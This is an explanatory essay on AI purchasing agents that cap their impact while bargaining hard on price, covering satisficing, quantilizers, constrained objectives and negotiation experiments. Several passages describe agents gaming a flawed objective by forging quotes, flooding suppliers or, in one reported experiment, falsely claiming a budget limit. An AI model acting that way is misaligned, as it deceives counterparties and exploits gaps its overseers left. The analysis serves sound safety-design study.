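# AI agents that limit their impact but bargain hard on price

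## Good-enough agents, impact limits and price

AI agents are programs that choose and carry out actions to pursue a goal for a person or firm, called the principal. Walmart, for example, has used AI chatbots to negotiate prices and terms with its suppliers. Whoever builds such an agent has to decide how hard it should push for a better deal. Work on AI safety favours agents that stop at a good enough result, because an agent that searches without limit for a slightly higher score may find a harmful way of getting it. But when an agent stops at a good enough price in a negotiation, the other side keeps any money the principal could have had if the agent had asked for more.

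One possible answer is to split the agent's objective. The designer sets modest limits on the agent's resource use, actions and side effects, and the agent gets the best price it can within them. The older idea of being satisfied with enough helps explain why someone would want this arrangement.

### Maximising and satisficing

A maximiser picks the option that scores highest on its objective, even if the next best is only slightly worse. A satisficer accepts any option that meets a set threshold, called its aspiration level, and has no preference among the options that meet it.

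The second idea comes from Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economists of the time assumed a chooser who could rank every possible outcome and work out which action led to the best one. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these calculations in choices of any complexity, so he proposed simpler rules that a limited mind could follow. The word "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", came a year later. His example is a man selling a house, who regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. Simon himself raised the objection that a rational seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both may be satisfactory.

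Part of his reply was that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller must take or refuse each before seeing the next. He worked out that, for a seller who knows the odds of different offers, the best acceptance price each day equals the amount the seller can expect by refusing and setting the best acceptance prices from then on. So a seller can arrive at a threshold by careful optimising. A seller who doesn't know the odds can start high, watch the offers and adjust.

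How much a satisficer differs from a maximiser depends on its threshold. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) studies an agent that chooses repeatedly among options whose average rewards it has to learn. If the threshold is halfway between the best and second-best averages, only the best option qualifies, so satisficing amounts to optimising. If no option can reach the threshold, the agent never stops exploring.

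Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, survey more than sixty years of research and find that satisficing typically does worse than optimising when the chooser knows the probabilities, but can be highly effective when the chooser does not. In Simon's house sale, offers come from a probability distribution that does not depend on the seller's acceptance price, whereas in a negotiation the counterparty may guess that price and offer exactly that much.

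### Why AI safety researchers took up the idea

Simon was worried about minds too weak to find the best option, whereas AI safety researchers worry about agents that are too good at finding it. A designer's written objective is usually an imperfect copy of what the designer wants. The difference may hardly matter among ordinary plans, but a very thorough search finds plans that score well because the written objective left something out.

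If an agent is scored only on the price it pays, asking for a discount or comparing quotes improves its score. Forging a quote from a rival supplier or breaking into the seller's pricing system might also improve it, and the score includes no penalty for either.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Two editors of the LessWrong forum's wiki, plex and TurnTrout (2020), describe mild optimisation as a way to reduce the problem. A mild optimiser pursues its goal without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. Satisficing is one candidate method, and quantilizing is another. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of options generated by a trusted source instead of taking the best one.

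The SatisfIA research project, led by Jobst Heitzig, goes further and drops the objective function. Its agents receive desired ranges for certain quantities. For example, a system managing the climate might be asked to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. The team also rejects satisficing, arguing that a satisficer still has a function for which more is better and just stops maximizing it early, which leaves it open to Goodhart's law.

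A more basic difficulty is that a threshold does not by itself make an agent mild. If the goal is pass or fail and the agent maximises its chance of passing, it can always use more resources to raise that chance from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. An agent that accepts any passing plan has a different fault, since it may choose a destructive one. One comment under Armstrong (2015), *Defining a limited satisficer*, gives the example of an agent that needs only to make ten paperclips. If "make ten paperclips and kill all humans" comes up first in its search, that plan passes too. Armstrong's own post starts from many people's informal picture of a satisficer as an agent that reaches its goal without making huge changes to the world, and argues that designers have to define this property and build it in.

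### A negotiation over one machine part

Suppose a purchasing agent is negotiating with a single seller for a machine part. The agent's principal values the part at $100, and the seller can supply it at a cost of $60. A reservation price is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept, so the buyer's is $100 and the seller's is $60. The $40 difference is the surplus, which the agreed price divides between them.

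*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard payoffs for a sale. If a buyer with reservation price b and a seller with reservation price s agree on a price p, the buyer gains b − p and the seller gains p − s. Both gain nothing if the talks fail. When s is $60 and b is $100, neither side is worse off for trading at any price in between, and every dollar off the price moves one dollar of gain from the seller to the buyer. John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution predicts an equal split of the gains when both sides would be left in the same position without a deal, so the price would be $80 and each side would gain $20.

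In practice, neither side knows the other's reservation price. The agent does not know that the seller could go down to $60, and the seller has to guess how far above $80 the buyer would go.

The reservation prices depend on each side's outside option, which is what it gets if this negotiation fails. Suppose a second dealer offers the same part for $90. The principal now has no reason to pay the first seller more than that, so the buyer's reservation price falls to $90, the surplus shrinks to $30 and an even split gives a price of $75. The buyer saves $5 without having to argue about what the part is worth.

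Suppose the agent has an aspiration level of $95, so that any price at or below $95 is good enough. If the seller asks for $95, the agent accepts, leaving the principal with $5 of the $40 surplus and the seller with $35. Language models already show some of this weakness. In a tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran among five leading models, the accommodating style of play gave buyers the smallest share of the surplus. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports agents that give in within the first few turns or reveal their price limits. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a "satisficing" gap and attributes it to the helpfulness and agreeableness that models pick up in general training.

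### The split objective and its neighbours

Under the split objective, the agent considers only ways of buying the part that keep its impact within fixed limits. Impact means what the agent changes or consumes beyond the agreed trade. Within these limits, the agent chooses the option it expects to get the best price. It has no threshold for a good enough price, so it prefers $79.99 to $80.

The split agent is easily confused with three simpler designs, and an invented example shows how they differ. A seller has offered $80. One more polite message would bring the price down to $79 at practically no cost. Sending 10,000 automated messages would wear the seller down to $75 and cost the principal $3 in computing. The split agent's designer has limited it to 40 messages.

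| Agent | Rule | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Plain satisficer | Accept any price up to $95 | Accepts $80, as it would have accepted $95 |
| Plain maximiser | Get the lowest price | Sends the barrage and pays $75 |
| Maximiser that pays its costs | Get the lowest total of price and own costs | Sends the barrage, because $78 in all is less than $79 |
| Split objective | Get the lowest price with at most 40 messages | Sends one more message and pays $79 |

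Working examples of the first two exist. SCML, a simulated supply-chain market in which programs trade with one another, includes a "satisficer" agent that tries to make a small profit at every step, with a setting for how much profit is satisfactory. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as negotiators, instructs its buyer to maximise a utility that consists only of its reservation price minus the price it pays, or zero if there is no deal.

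A maximiser that takes its costs into account is the design most likely to be mistaken for an agent that limits its impact but bargains hard on price, since it too has a reason to hold back. Simon considered a version of this design. He observed that if a chooser could measure both the payoff and the cost of finding alternatives in money, a weighted sum of the two would determine how persistently it should search. He objected that choosers generally know neither the costs nor the right weights.

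The arithmetic of the example raises two further objections for a purchasing agent. First, the agent's restraint weakens as the stakes rise. On an order of 1,000 parts, bringing the price from $79 to $75 saves $4,000, and the agent would spend most of that on more messages, whereas a limit of 40 messages would not change. Second, the agent's total omits burdens on other people, such as the time the seller's staff spend reading the messages, unless someone charges the agent for them. A high enough charge on each message would produce the same choice as the limit in any one case, but the designer would need to know the stakes beforehand to set it.

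### Older parts, new combination

The idea of limiting some quantities while maximising another is at least as old as satisficing. Simon contrasted planners' search for a feasible plan with their search for the optimal one. In his example, a mobilisation plan is feasible if it needs no more workers and steel-making capacity than the economy has, and the optimal plan is the feasible one with the highest payoff. The split objective has the same form, with impact in place of labour and steel, and price in place of payoff. Simon recommended stopping at feasibility, with a minimum payoff as one more requirement, which gives a plain satisficer.

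The closest named approach is "satisficing alignment", which *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes for text generation. A language model maximises one quality of its answers, such as helpfulness, while other qualities only have to reach a threshold, because improving them beyond a certain point adds little. In a preliminary check with a harmlessness score running from −36 to 0, GPT-4 classified over 90 per cent of the answers scoring −12 or better as harmless, so a threshold of −12 seemed enough. In the main experiment, on a set of safety-related prompts, the method beat the leading alternative by 22.3 per cent on helpfulness, again with GPT-4 as judge, while meeting the harmlessness threshold. This is fair evidence that the approach works for text generation, but much weaker evidence that it would work in a market, where a counterparty pushes back and the agent's effects are harder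 to score than a paragraph of text.

Other related proposals differ in what the agent optimises. Another comment under Armstrong's post reverses the split by having the agent choose, among the good-enough solutions, the one with the least effort and external harm. To keep a room properly lit, such an agent would try the curtains before launching a satellite to block the sun. It would minimise its impact but accept any good-enough price, so a seller could still charge it $95. The SatisfIA researchers have also worked on goals with several criteria, which *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) treats formally. A related post, *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, uses a purchase as its example, with a number of apples to buy and a maximum amount to spend. But the spending limit there is another target range, so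 an agent that has met it has no reason to haggle.

No one seems to have proposed the full combination for markets under its own name. LessWrong's list of posts on the topic *Satisficer* has twenty entries from 2011 to 2024, and none of their titles describes the combination. Armstrong comes close to the underlying problem in one line, which he doesn't develop, saying that trade between satisficers might be "sub-Pareto", meaning that they might miss a deal that would leave one side better off and neither worse off. The case for the split therefore rests largely on inference from work done for other purposes.

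### Two promises

One of the two promises a designer makes by adopting the split objective is that counterparties cannot exploit the agent. A seller should not be able to charge $95 just because the agent would accept it, since the agent will keep trying for $94 as long as a permitted move might get it. This does not guarantee a good price, because a seller with another buyer waiting at $95 has no reason to take less, however hard the agent bargains.

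The other promise is that optimisation stays bounded, so the agent does not look for extreme ways to save a dollar. Here only the limits provide that bound, because within them the agent is an ordinary maximiser.

The promises need separate tests, since a design can keep one and break the other. The natural test for exploitation is to compare the agent's price with what a plain maximiser would get from the same seller. The price is very little help in testing for bounded optimisation, which requires looking at what the agent did to get it, including anything the impact measure failed to count. The two promises also conflict. A limit of one message would spare the seller's staff a lot of trouble, but it would leave the agent with a single offer and no way to answer a refusal.

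## How a counterparty exploits an agent that accepts good enough

In the machine-part negotiation, a satisficer with an aspiration level of $95 left its principal with $5 of the $40 surplus. The agent accepts any price up to $95, and the seller knows this limit or can learn it. A seller who wants as much money as possible therefore asks for exactly $95.

If the agent accepts every price up to T, and the seller's cost s is below T, the seller earns p − s at any accepted price p. That profit is largest when p equals T. At that price, a buyer with reservation price b keeps b − T, whatever the seller's cost. If b is $100 and the seller's cost falls from $60 to $40, the surplus grows from $40 to $60 and the seller keeps all of the extra $20.

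The threshold offers some protection. Suppose the seller can make one final offer and knows that the part is worth $100 to the buyer. A plain maximiser will accept a price of $99.99, because a gain of one cent is better than none. The satisficer refuses anything above $95, so it does better. The maximiser does better when the buyer can make a counter-offer, wait or go elsewhere, because at $95 it still has a reason to seek a lower price and the satisficer doesn't. How much the satisficer's indifference costs the buyer depends on how easily the seller can find the threshold and on whether other sellers want the business.

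### How a seller finds the threshold

A designer can keep the threshold secret. Suppose the seller knows only that it is between $60 and $100, with every value equally likely, and can make only one offer. An offer of p has a (100 − p)/40 chance of success and earns p − 60 if it succeeds, so the seller maximizes its expected profit by offering $80. The agent with the $95 threshold accepts, and its principal gains $20 instead of $5 without any hard bargaining.

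Most of that protection disappears if the seller can make several offers. The seller can start at $100 and come down a dollar at a time. The satisficer refuses five offers and accepts the sixth, at $95. A maximiser could notice that each refusal brings a lower offer, and keep refusing. The seller's method works less well if the buyer has to leave after two or three offers, because the seller then has to take bigger steps and may end up well below $95.

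A seller can also find the agent's threshold through repeated dealings. A supplier who sells the same part every month can ask for $80 in the first month, $90 in the second and $95 in the third, halving the range of possible thresholds each time. Whenever the agent refuses a price, the supplier can go back to the last one the agent accepted. Six such tests narrow a $40 range to about 60 cents. A buyer that cared about its total spending over the year would have a reason to refuse $95 in the third month, to keep later prices down, but a satisficer that judges each purchase separately would not. Letting the threshold adjust to experience, as Simon's house seller does, is not necessarily safer, because a patient supplier can wait for the agent to relax its threshold after a run of refusals.

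In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a program, which they call a Bayesian agent, that learns about other traders in much the same way. In their game, groups of three players swapped coloured chips, and each player privately placed a different value on most of the colours. The program starts with a set of possible valuations for the other players and, after each response to a trade, discards those that don't fit the response. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. It assumes that other players accept any trade that leaves them better off, which amounts to a very low aspiration level. A seller's software could apply the same method to prices.

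Sometimes the seller doesn't need to search for the buyer's budget, because the buyer reveals it. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had language models negotiate over electronics, vehicles and property. They told each buyer not to reveal its budget unless necessary. Many buyers revealed it anyway when the seller asked early in the conversation, and sellers then based their offers on that figure. When the budget was 20 per cent above the retail price, four of the nine models sometimes agreed to pay more than retail.

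If many firms use the same purchasing agent with the same default threshold, a supplier who works out the threshold while dealing with one firm could use it on the others.

### Competing sellers

Competition normally protects a buyer who knows little about sellers' costs. Suppose one seller can supply the part for $60 and another for $70, and the buyer takes the lower offer. The sellers undercut each other until the price falls just below $70, where the second seller drops out. The buyer needs no bargaining skill, only a preference for the lower price. A satisficer that accepts any price up to $95 treats offers of $95 and $70 as equally good, so neither seller wins more business by cutting its price below $95. If the agent takes the first acceptable offer, the sellers compete to answer quickly instead.

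Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, saw a similar pattern in a simulated market where agents acting for consumers dealt with agents acting for restaurants and contractors. The researchers told each consumer's agent to find the cheapest business that met all of the consumer's requirements, but the agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues describe this as "satisficing with the first acceptable offer" and report that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was below that range in the mildest case, where GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent.

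A buyer that takes the first offer loses nothing if the later ones are no better, so these figures are better evidence of haste than of overpayment. Another of the researchers' experiments gives some idea of how much haste can lose a buyer. When they raised the number of search results from three to 100 in the restaurant market, consumers' total gains fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many they could see. The researchers suspect that a longer list brought in more poor proposals early on, which the agents were inclined to accept. So a wider choice of sellers did not help these buyers as it would help one that compared offers. The market was static, so sellers could not learn a buyer's habits from one purchase and use them in the next.

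### Training a buyer to keep bargaining

The most detailed evidence on what a buyer gives up by settling comes from a training experiment in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. A language model with 30 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, bargained as a buyer over products from Amazon listings. The seller was a copy of the same model. The buyer had a secret budget, the seller had a secret cost, and each had six turns to agree on a price.

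The buyer was trained with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a high reward. When the seller's cost C was below the buyer's budget B, the reward for a deal at price P was the buyer's share of the surplus, (B − P)/(B − C). This equals 1 when the buyer pays only the seller's cost and 0 when it spends its whole budget. Talks that ended without a deal also earned 0, except that offering more than the budget ended the talks and earned −1. For some products the seller's cost was higher than the buyer's budget, so the buyer also had to learn when to walk away.

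Training took 60 steps, with 512 practice negotiations in each. At first, the buyer's opening offers were usually close to its budget. Over the first 12 steps it learned to start much lower, and between steps 12 and 20 its offers were so low that it closed fewer deals than at any other point in training. It then raised its opening offers slightly, and the number of deals recovered. After step 30 it lowered them again, but about 90 per cent of negotiations still ended in a deal. The researchers attributed this to better persuasion over longer conversations.

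They then tested the buyer on 128 products that were not in its training data, with four negotiations for each. They compared it with the untrained model and with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, set to reason at length before answering.

| Buyer | Reward | Deals closed | Share of surplus on closed deals | Budget overshoots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 30B model | 0.013 | 73.4% | 0.24 | 10.35% |
| Trained 30B model | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.84 | 0.10% |
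| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 0.44 | 0.00% |

In the machine-part example, these shares would mean prices of about $90 for the untrained buyer, $66 for the trained one and $82 for GPT-5.4. The untrained buyer's reward is much lower than its share of the surplus because it earned nothing when talks failed and was penalized for going over budget. Its share of the surplus on closed deals is therefore the better measure of how much sellers took from it.

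One of the test products was a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50, but the seller refused and asked for $60. The buyer then offered $56, adding that this was its maximum budget, and the seller accepted. The seller got the whole surplus of $32.76. The researchers call this "naive satisficing" and say the model treated its budget as a target.

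The trained buyer opened at $10 for the same bottle. The seller said it could not go below $30. The buyer offered $25, the seller countered at $35, and the buyer then offered $30, saying that was the most it could pay. The seller accepted, which left the buyer with 79 per cent of the surplus. The buyer's claim was false, since it had another $26 to spend, and a reward based only on price gives a model no reason to avoid such claims.

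A buyer that keeps pushing also loses some deals. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, which the trained buyer had never faced in training, the trained buyer closed 75 per cent of its deals and earned an average reward of 0.408. A GPT-5.4 buyer facing the same seller closed 91.4 per cent but earned only 0.182. (The paper also gives 0.408 as the trained buyer's share on closed deals. This does not fit a test in which a quarter of the talks ended without a deal, so the reward is the safer figure.)

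The reward treats a failed negotiation as costing nothing, but a firm that needs a part to keep its factory running would count it as a loss. On these figures, GPT-5.4's more accommodating style would be better for the buyer only if each failure cost more than roughly 1.4 times the whole surplus, or about $55 for the machine part.

The researchers also tested the trained buyer against a seller instructed to refuse almost every offer. The buyer closed 40 per cent of its deals and earned an average reward of 0.12. Even a skilled buyer that always prefers a lower price gets little from a seller that won't compromise.

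### Settling early and offering too much

Zhu and colleagues found signs of the same behaviour when they varied the buyer's budget. They used five levels, from 80 per cent of the seller's estimated wholesale cost to 120 per cent of the retail price, and told every buyer to get the lowest price it could. As the budget rose, buyers tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it came within the budget. The average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the two ends of the range. The agents behaved as if the budget, which a user sets to prevent overspending, were an aspiration level.

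Part of this gap may exist simply because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only close a deal at a discount, however little effort it makes. But this does not explain the quick acceptances, which the researchers saw mainly when the budget was at or above the retail price.

When the seller ran on DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, buyers running on the weaker GPT-3.5 paid only about 2 per cent more than buyers that also ran on DeepSeek-R1. That figure can understate the loss because it is a percentage of the full price, not of the buyer's gain. If the machine part would otherwise sell for $80, paying 2 per cent more costs the buyer $1.60, which is 8 per cent of its $20 gain.

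Qian and colleagues ran the chip-trading game with 216 people, with their Bayesian agents and with two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The language models tended to propose trades that gained them little or lost them money, sometimes offering as many as five chips for one. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they gave, and the other players often refused. Even so, groups of Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80 per cent of the largest possible total gain, compared with 54 to 69 per cent for groups of people or of GPT-4o agents.

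The experiment did not test whether aggressive traders exploit cautious ones. Every group contained only one kind of player, so no Bayesian agent ever traded with a language model. The totals measure how much value each group created through trade, so they don't show who would get the larger share in a mixed group. Qian and colleagues warn that more aggressive counterparts could exploit the language models' concessions, which is a reasonable inference from the offers the models made.

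### Weak skill or a satisficing objective

None of the buyers in these experiments had instructions to stop at a good enough price. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the buyer's instructions were to spend as little as possible, "not just reaching your budget". In the cologne negotiation, the untrained buyer wrote in its private notes that it wanted the lowest possible price, but in the same sentence it described $60 as within its $56 budget. This looks more like a maximiser making mistakes than a satisficer working as intended.

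Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* that models disclose private information and concede too soon because they learn open, agreeable habits as assistants. In a simulated marketplace, training a small model with 4 billion parameters to negotiate raised its share of the surplus as a buyer from 0.174 to 0.838. The proportion of its opening offers as a buyer that were below its target price rose from 3 to 78 per cent.

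Some general-purpose models already do well without this training. In the same marketplace, GPT-5.5 scored 0.985, capturing almost all of the surplus. Progress has not been steady, since GPT-4.1 scored 0.804 and the later GPT-5.2 scored 0.727. A score close to 1 may also mean that the seller was easy to beat. Still, the result suggests that much of the weakness in the other experiments comes from poor skill or unhelpful habits, which developers can correct.

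A satisficing objective can lead to the same $95 purchase, but it is a different problem. Greater ability would probably help a model that seeks lower prices obtain them, but a more capable satisficer would still accept $95 because its objective gives it no reason to send another message to get $94. The designer could set a tougher threshold, but the agent would still have no reason to bargain for a price below it.

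The training experiments cannot separate these two causes. They rewarded the buyer for every dollar it saved and gave it thousands of negotiations to practise, so both its aims and its skill may have changed. A cleaner test would use one capable model throughout. In half of the negotiations it would be told to accept any price up to $95, and in the other half to get the lowest price it could. Some of the sellers would know the threshold and others would not. None of the five papers makes this comparison, so nobody can yet say how much of the untrained buyers' losses a skilled satisficer would also suffer.

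## Four ways to write the objective

If an agent is told to get the lowest price it can "within modest limits on impact", the designer has to settle questions that the limits raise, such as whether they apply to every plan or only on average, and what the agent should do if no plan meets them. Different answers lead to different formulas, which can lead the agent to make different purchases.

Suppose the purchasing agent has four plans for buying the machine part, which is worth $100 to its principal. The numbers are invented.

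| Plan | What the agent does | Price | Impact score | Probability under the trusted source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Asks for one quote | $90 | 1 | 60% |
| B | Asks for five quotes | $75 | 3 | 35% |
| C | Claims falsely that a rival has made a lower offer | $68 | 3 | 4% |
| D | Floods suppliers with fake requests | $62 | 9 | 1% |

The impact score counts messages and the time suppliers' staff spend on them. It doesn't count the lie in plan C, so plans B and C score the same. The last column matters only for quantilizing, where the trusted source could be a record of how the firm's human buyers behave.

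For a plan x, let G(x) be the expected gain, which is $100 minus the expected price, and let I(x) be the impact score. L is the limit on that score, which is 4 here.

### A ceiling or a charge

The simplest version of the split objective puts a ceiling on impact:

maximise G(x), subject to I(x) ≤ L

If the designer has several impact scores, each gets its own limit and a plan must meet them all. In the example, plan D exceeds the limit of 4, so the agent can't choose it. Plan C has the largest gain of the other three, at $32, so the agent chooses it and tells the lie.

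A weighted sum has no limit. It charges the agent w dollars for each unit of impact:

maximise G(x) − w × I(x)

With a charge of $0.50 per unit, plan D comes to 38 − 4.50 = $33.50 and plan C to 32 − 1.50 = $30.50, so the agent chooses plan D and floods the suppliers. Above $1 it switches to plan C, and above $11 to plan A. The $1 threshold applies only to an order for one part. For ten parts it would be $10.

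Neither a charge nor a ceiling makes the agent choose plan B, the honest search for quotes, because plan C has the same impact score and a lower price. A ceiling from 3 up to 9 gives plan C, and one from 1 up to 3 gives plan A. Both formulas can discourage the lie in plan C only if it raises the impact score.

The ceiling and the charge become much more alike if the ceiling applies to average impact and the agent can choose at random. Under an average ceiling of 4, the agent does best by picking plan C five times in six and plan D once in six, which gives an average impact of exactly 4. It pays $67 on average and floods suppliers in one purchase out of six. The same lottery is among the best choices for an agent charged exactly $1, since that agent finds C and D equally good.

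*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses this link to control a language model without retraining it. One scoring model rates each answer's helpfulness, r, and another rates its harmfulness, c. The designer sets a limit on average harmfulness. The method then finds a weight λ for harmfulness and scores every answer as r − λc. It also penalizes drifting away from the model's usual answers.

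The researchers prove that the problem reduces to finding the right λ, provided some way of answering has an average harmfulness strictly below the limit. Average harmfulness never rises as λ rises, so a program can try a value, check whether the average is above or below the limit, and halve the range of possible values each time. If the limit makes any difference, the search ends where average harmfulness equals the limit. The resulting λ is a shadow price, the amount by which the objective would improve if the designer relaxed the limit by one unit. The designer therefore chooses a limit, which is easier to explain than a charge, and the program works out the charge.

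They tested the method on two models with about 3 billion parameters each. In the version that fits the theory best, the model wrote several complete answers to a prompt and the program kept the one with the highest score. For the Llama model, the calibrated charge was 0.6. Smaller charges broke the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than the limit required. These results come from learned scoring models. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead, its ratings of this version were nearly the same with no charge, the calibrated charge and a much higher one. The researchers found that GPT-4o-mini tended to treat helpfulness and harmlessness as a single quality, with a correlation of 0.73 between its two ratings, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That is a plausible explanation for the similar ratings, but the benefit of the calibrated charge still has no support from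 an independent judge.

An average limit is also a weak guarantee for a purchasing agent, because it can allow a single purchase with a large impact. Nine purchases with an impact of 1 and a tenth with an impact of 31 average 4. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that controlling only the expected cost can miss rare but severe failures, and some of them have worked on stricter versions that retrain the model.

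*Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, the "satisficing alignment" paper, uses the same mathematics but applies the thresholds each time the model chooses its next word or part of a word. Searching for the exact charge at every step would take too long, so the method estimates it with a formula. The thresholds therefore hold only approximately, and still only on average. Raising the harmlessness threshold made the answers less helpful, while the gains in harmlessness levelled off. The paper leaves open whether thresholds reduce the damage from pushing a flawed score too far, which a designer who wants bounded optimisation needs to know.

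### Thresholds before price

A thresholded lexicographic order compares plans the way a dictionary orders words. A dictionary uses the second letter only when the first letters are the same, and the agent compares prices only when two plans do equally well on the impact thresholds.

To write this down, let the excess of a plan be the amount by which it breaks the limit:

E(x) = I(x) − L if the plan is over the limit, and 0 if it is not

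The agent prefers the plan with the smaller excess. If two plans have the same excess, it prefers the one with the lower price. Plans A, B and C have an excess of 0 and plan D has an excess of 5, so the agent compares A, B and C on price and chooses C, as it would under a ceiling.

The two rules can differ only if no plan meets every limit. Suppose the agent has mistakenly sent too many requests, so its impact is already 5 and it cannot bring the total below 4.5. Under a ceiling, it has no permitted plan, and the designer has to specify separately whether it should stop or ask a person. Under the lexicographic order, it should get as close to 4.5 as it can, whatever that does to the price. It would give up the entire $40 surplus to reduce its excess from 0.51 to 0.50. That could be reasonable for serious harm, but it is odd for a few extra emails.

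A designer who uses several impact scores also has to rank them. If misleading a supplier ranks as worse than wasting its staff's time, an agent that can't avoid both will waste any amount of their time to avoid misleading the supplier even slightly.

Uncertainty causes more trouble. If the agent ranks plans by their probability of staying within the limits, it will choose plan A with a 99.9 per cent chance over plan B with a 99.8 per cent chance, regardless of the $15 difference in price. Exact ties are rare, so the agent would almost never compare prices. The designer can avoid this by setting a threshold for the probability too, for instance by treating every plan with at least a 99 per cent chance as equally acceptable.

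A charge on the excess alone can produce the same choice as the lexicographic order in any one case. In the example, $1.21 per unit is enough, because plan D is $6 cheaper than plan C and 5 units over the limit. Larger orders would need a larger charge, and the lexicographic order behaves like a charge with no upper bound. These points follow from the definitions, not from tests on purchasing agents.

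### Quantilizing the permitted plans

Under either of these rules, the agent searches the permitted plans for the lowest price, so it chooses plan C every time. A quantilizer searches less hard. Jessica Taylor proposed the design at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of AI safety. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't consider whether it will cause a crash.

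The third version of the split discards the plans over the limit and quantilizes the rest by price. Without plan D, the trusted source's probabilities add up to 99 per cent. Dividing each by 0.99 gives 60.6 per cent for plan A, 35.4 per cent for B and 4.0 per cent for C. With q = 0.4, the agent draws from the cheapest 40 per cent of this distribution. It takes all of C's share, all of B's and a small part of A's, then divides each by 0.4 so that the probabilities add up to 100 per cent again. The agent therefore picks plan C about 10 per cent of the time, B about 88 per cent and A about 2 per cent.

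The quantilizer pays $74.52 on average, compared with $83.81 for copying the trusted source within the limit and $68 under the ceiling. So it gets more than half of the possible saving and lies in one purchase out of ten instead of every time. The impact limit contributes less, because without it the agent would choose plan D 2.5 per cent of the time.

A smaller q makes the agent bargain harder. At q = 0.04, plan C alone fills the top 4 per cent, so the agent always lies. At q = 1, it copies the permitted part of the trusted source.

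**The bound on harm.** Let t(x) be the probability that the trusted source chooses plan x, and a(x) the probability that the agent does. The agent gives a plan in the top fraction a probability of t(x)/q. A plan on the boundary gets less than that, and the rest get 0. So for every plan,

a(x) ≤ t(x)/q

Now let h(x) be the harm that plan x does, which can be any amount from 0 upwards. Multiplying both sides by h(x) and adding up over all plans gives

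expected harm from the agent ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted source

The designer does not need to know h, because the proof works for any harm that is never negative, including one that nobody thought of. If plan C does $100 of damage that the impact score misses, the permitted part of the trusted source causes an average of $4.04 of damage per purchase, the quantilizer causes $10.10 (exactly 2.5 times as much), and the ceiling causes $100.

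A quantilizer also gets the lowest average price of any agent that keeps this promise for every possible harm. An agent that gave some plan x a probability above t(x)/q would break the promise if all the harm came from that plan. Within that limit, an agent gets the lowest average price by giving the cheapest plans the full t(x)/q and the others nothing, which is what a quantilizer does.

The bound is a multiple of the trusted source's harm, so it is reassuring only if the source is fairly safe. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the LessWrong forum, gives a reason to trust human examples: a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but should not leave out mistakes they often make. This reasoning applies fairly well to ordinary purchasing, but much less well to a trade where human buyers routinely lie.

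Discarding plans changes the source too. In the example, it removes only 1 per cent of the probability, so the upper bound on the agent's harm rises from 2.5 to 2.53 times that of the original source. If the limit ruled out 90 per cent of what human buyers do, the bound would be 25 times. The remaining 10 per cent might also contain a larger share of plans that cause harm in ways the score doesn't measure.

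The bound covers a single draw. If the agent buys a part every month and the harms add up, the yearly total stays within 2.5 times the source's. But some harms come from a pattern of choices. Suppose suppliers stop answering a firm that asks five of them for quotes in twelve consecutive months. The source restricted to permitted plans would choose plan B twelve times in a row about four times in a million. The quantilizer would do so 23 per cent of the time, roughly 60,000 times as often. To keep the original bound, the agent would have to quantilize over plans for the whole year, which are much harder to list and rank.

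The proof also assumes that a plan does the same harm whoever chooses it. This assumption may fail, because a supplier who has learned to check every claim from a purchasing program may still believe a false claim from a human buyer.

Many language-model systems already use a similar method called best-of-N sampling, which draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. A given plan's chance of appearing among N draws is at most N times its original probability, so N takes the place of 1/q in the bound. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies how this method can exploit errors in a score. The paper proves that if the candidates' true quality follows a bell curve, the expected improvement over the average candidate is at most √(2 log N) standard deviations, even with perfect selection. Going from 10 draws to 1,000 raises the expected improvement from about 1.5 standard deviations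 to 3.2, but makes the bound on harm a hundred times looser. If possible prices also followed a bell curve, a fairly mild search would capture most of the available saving.

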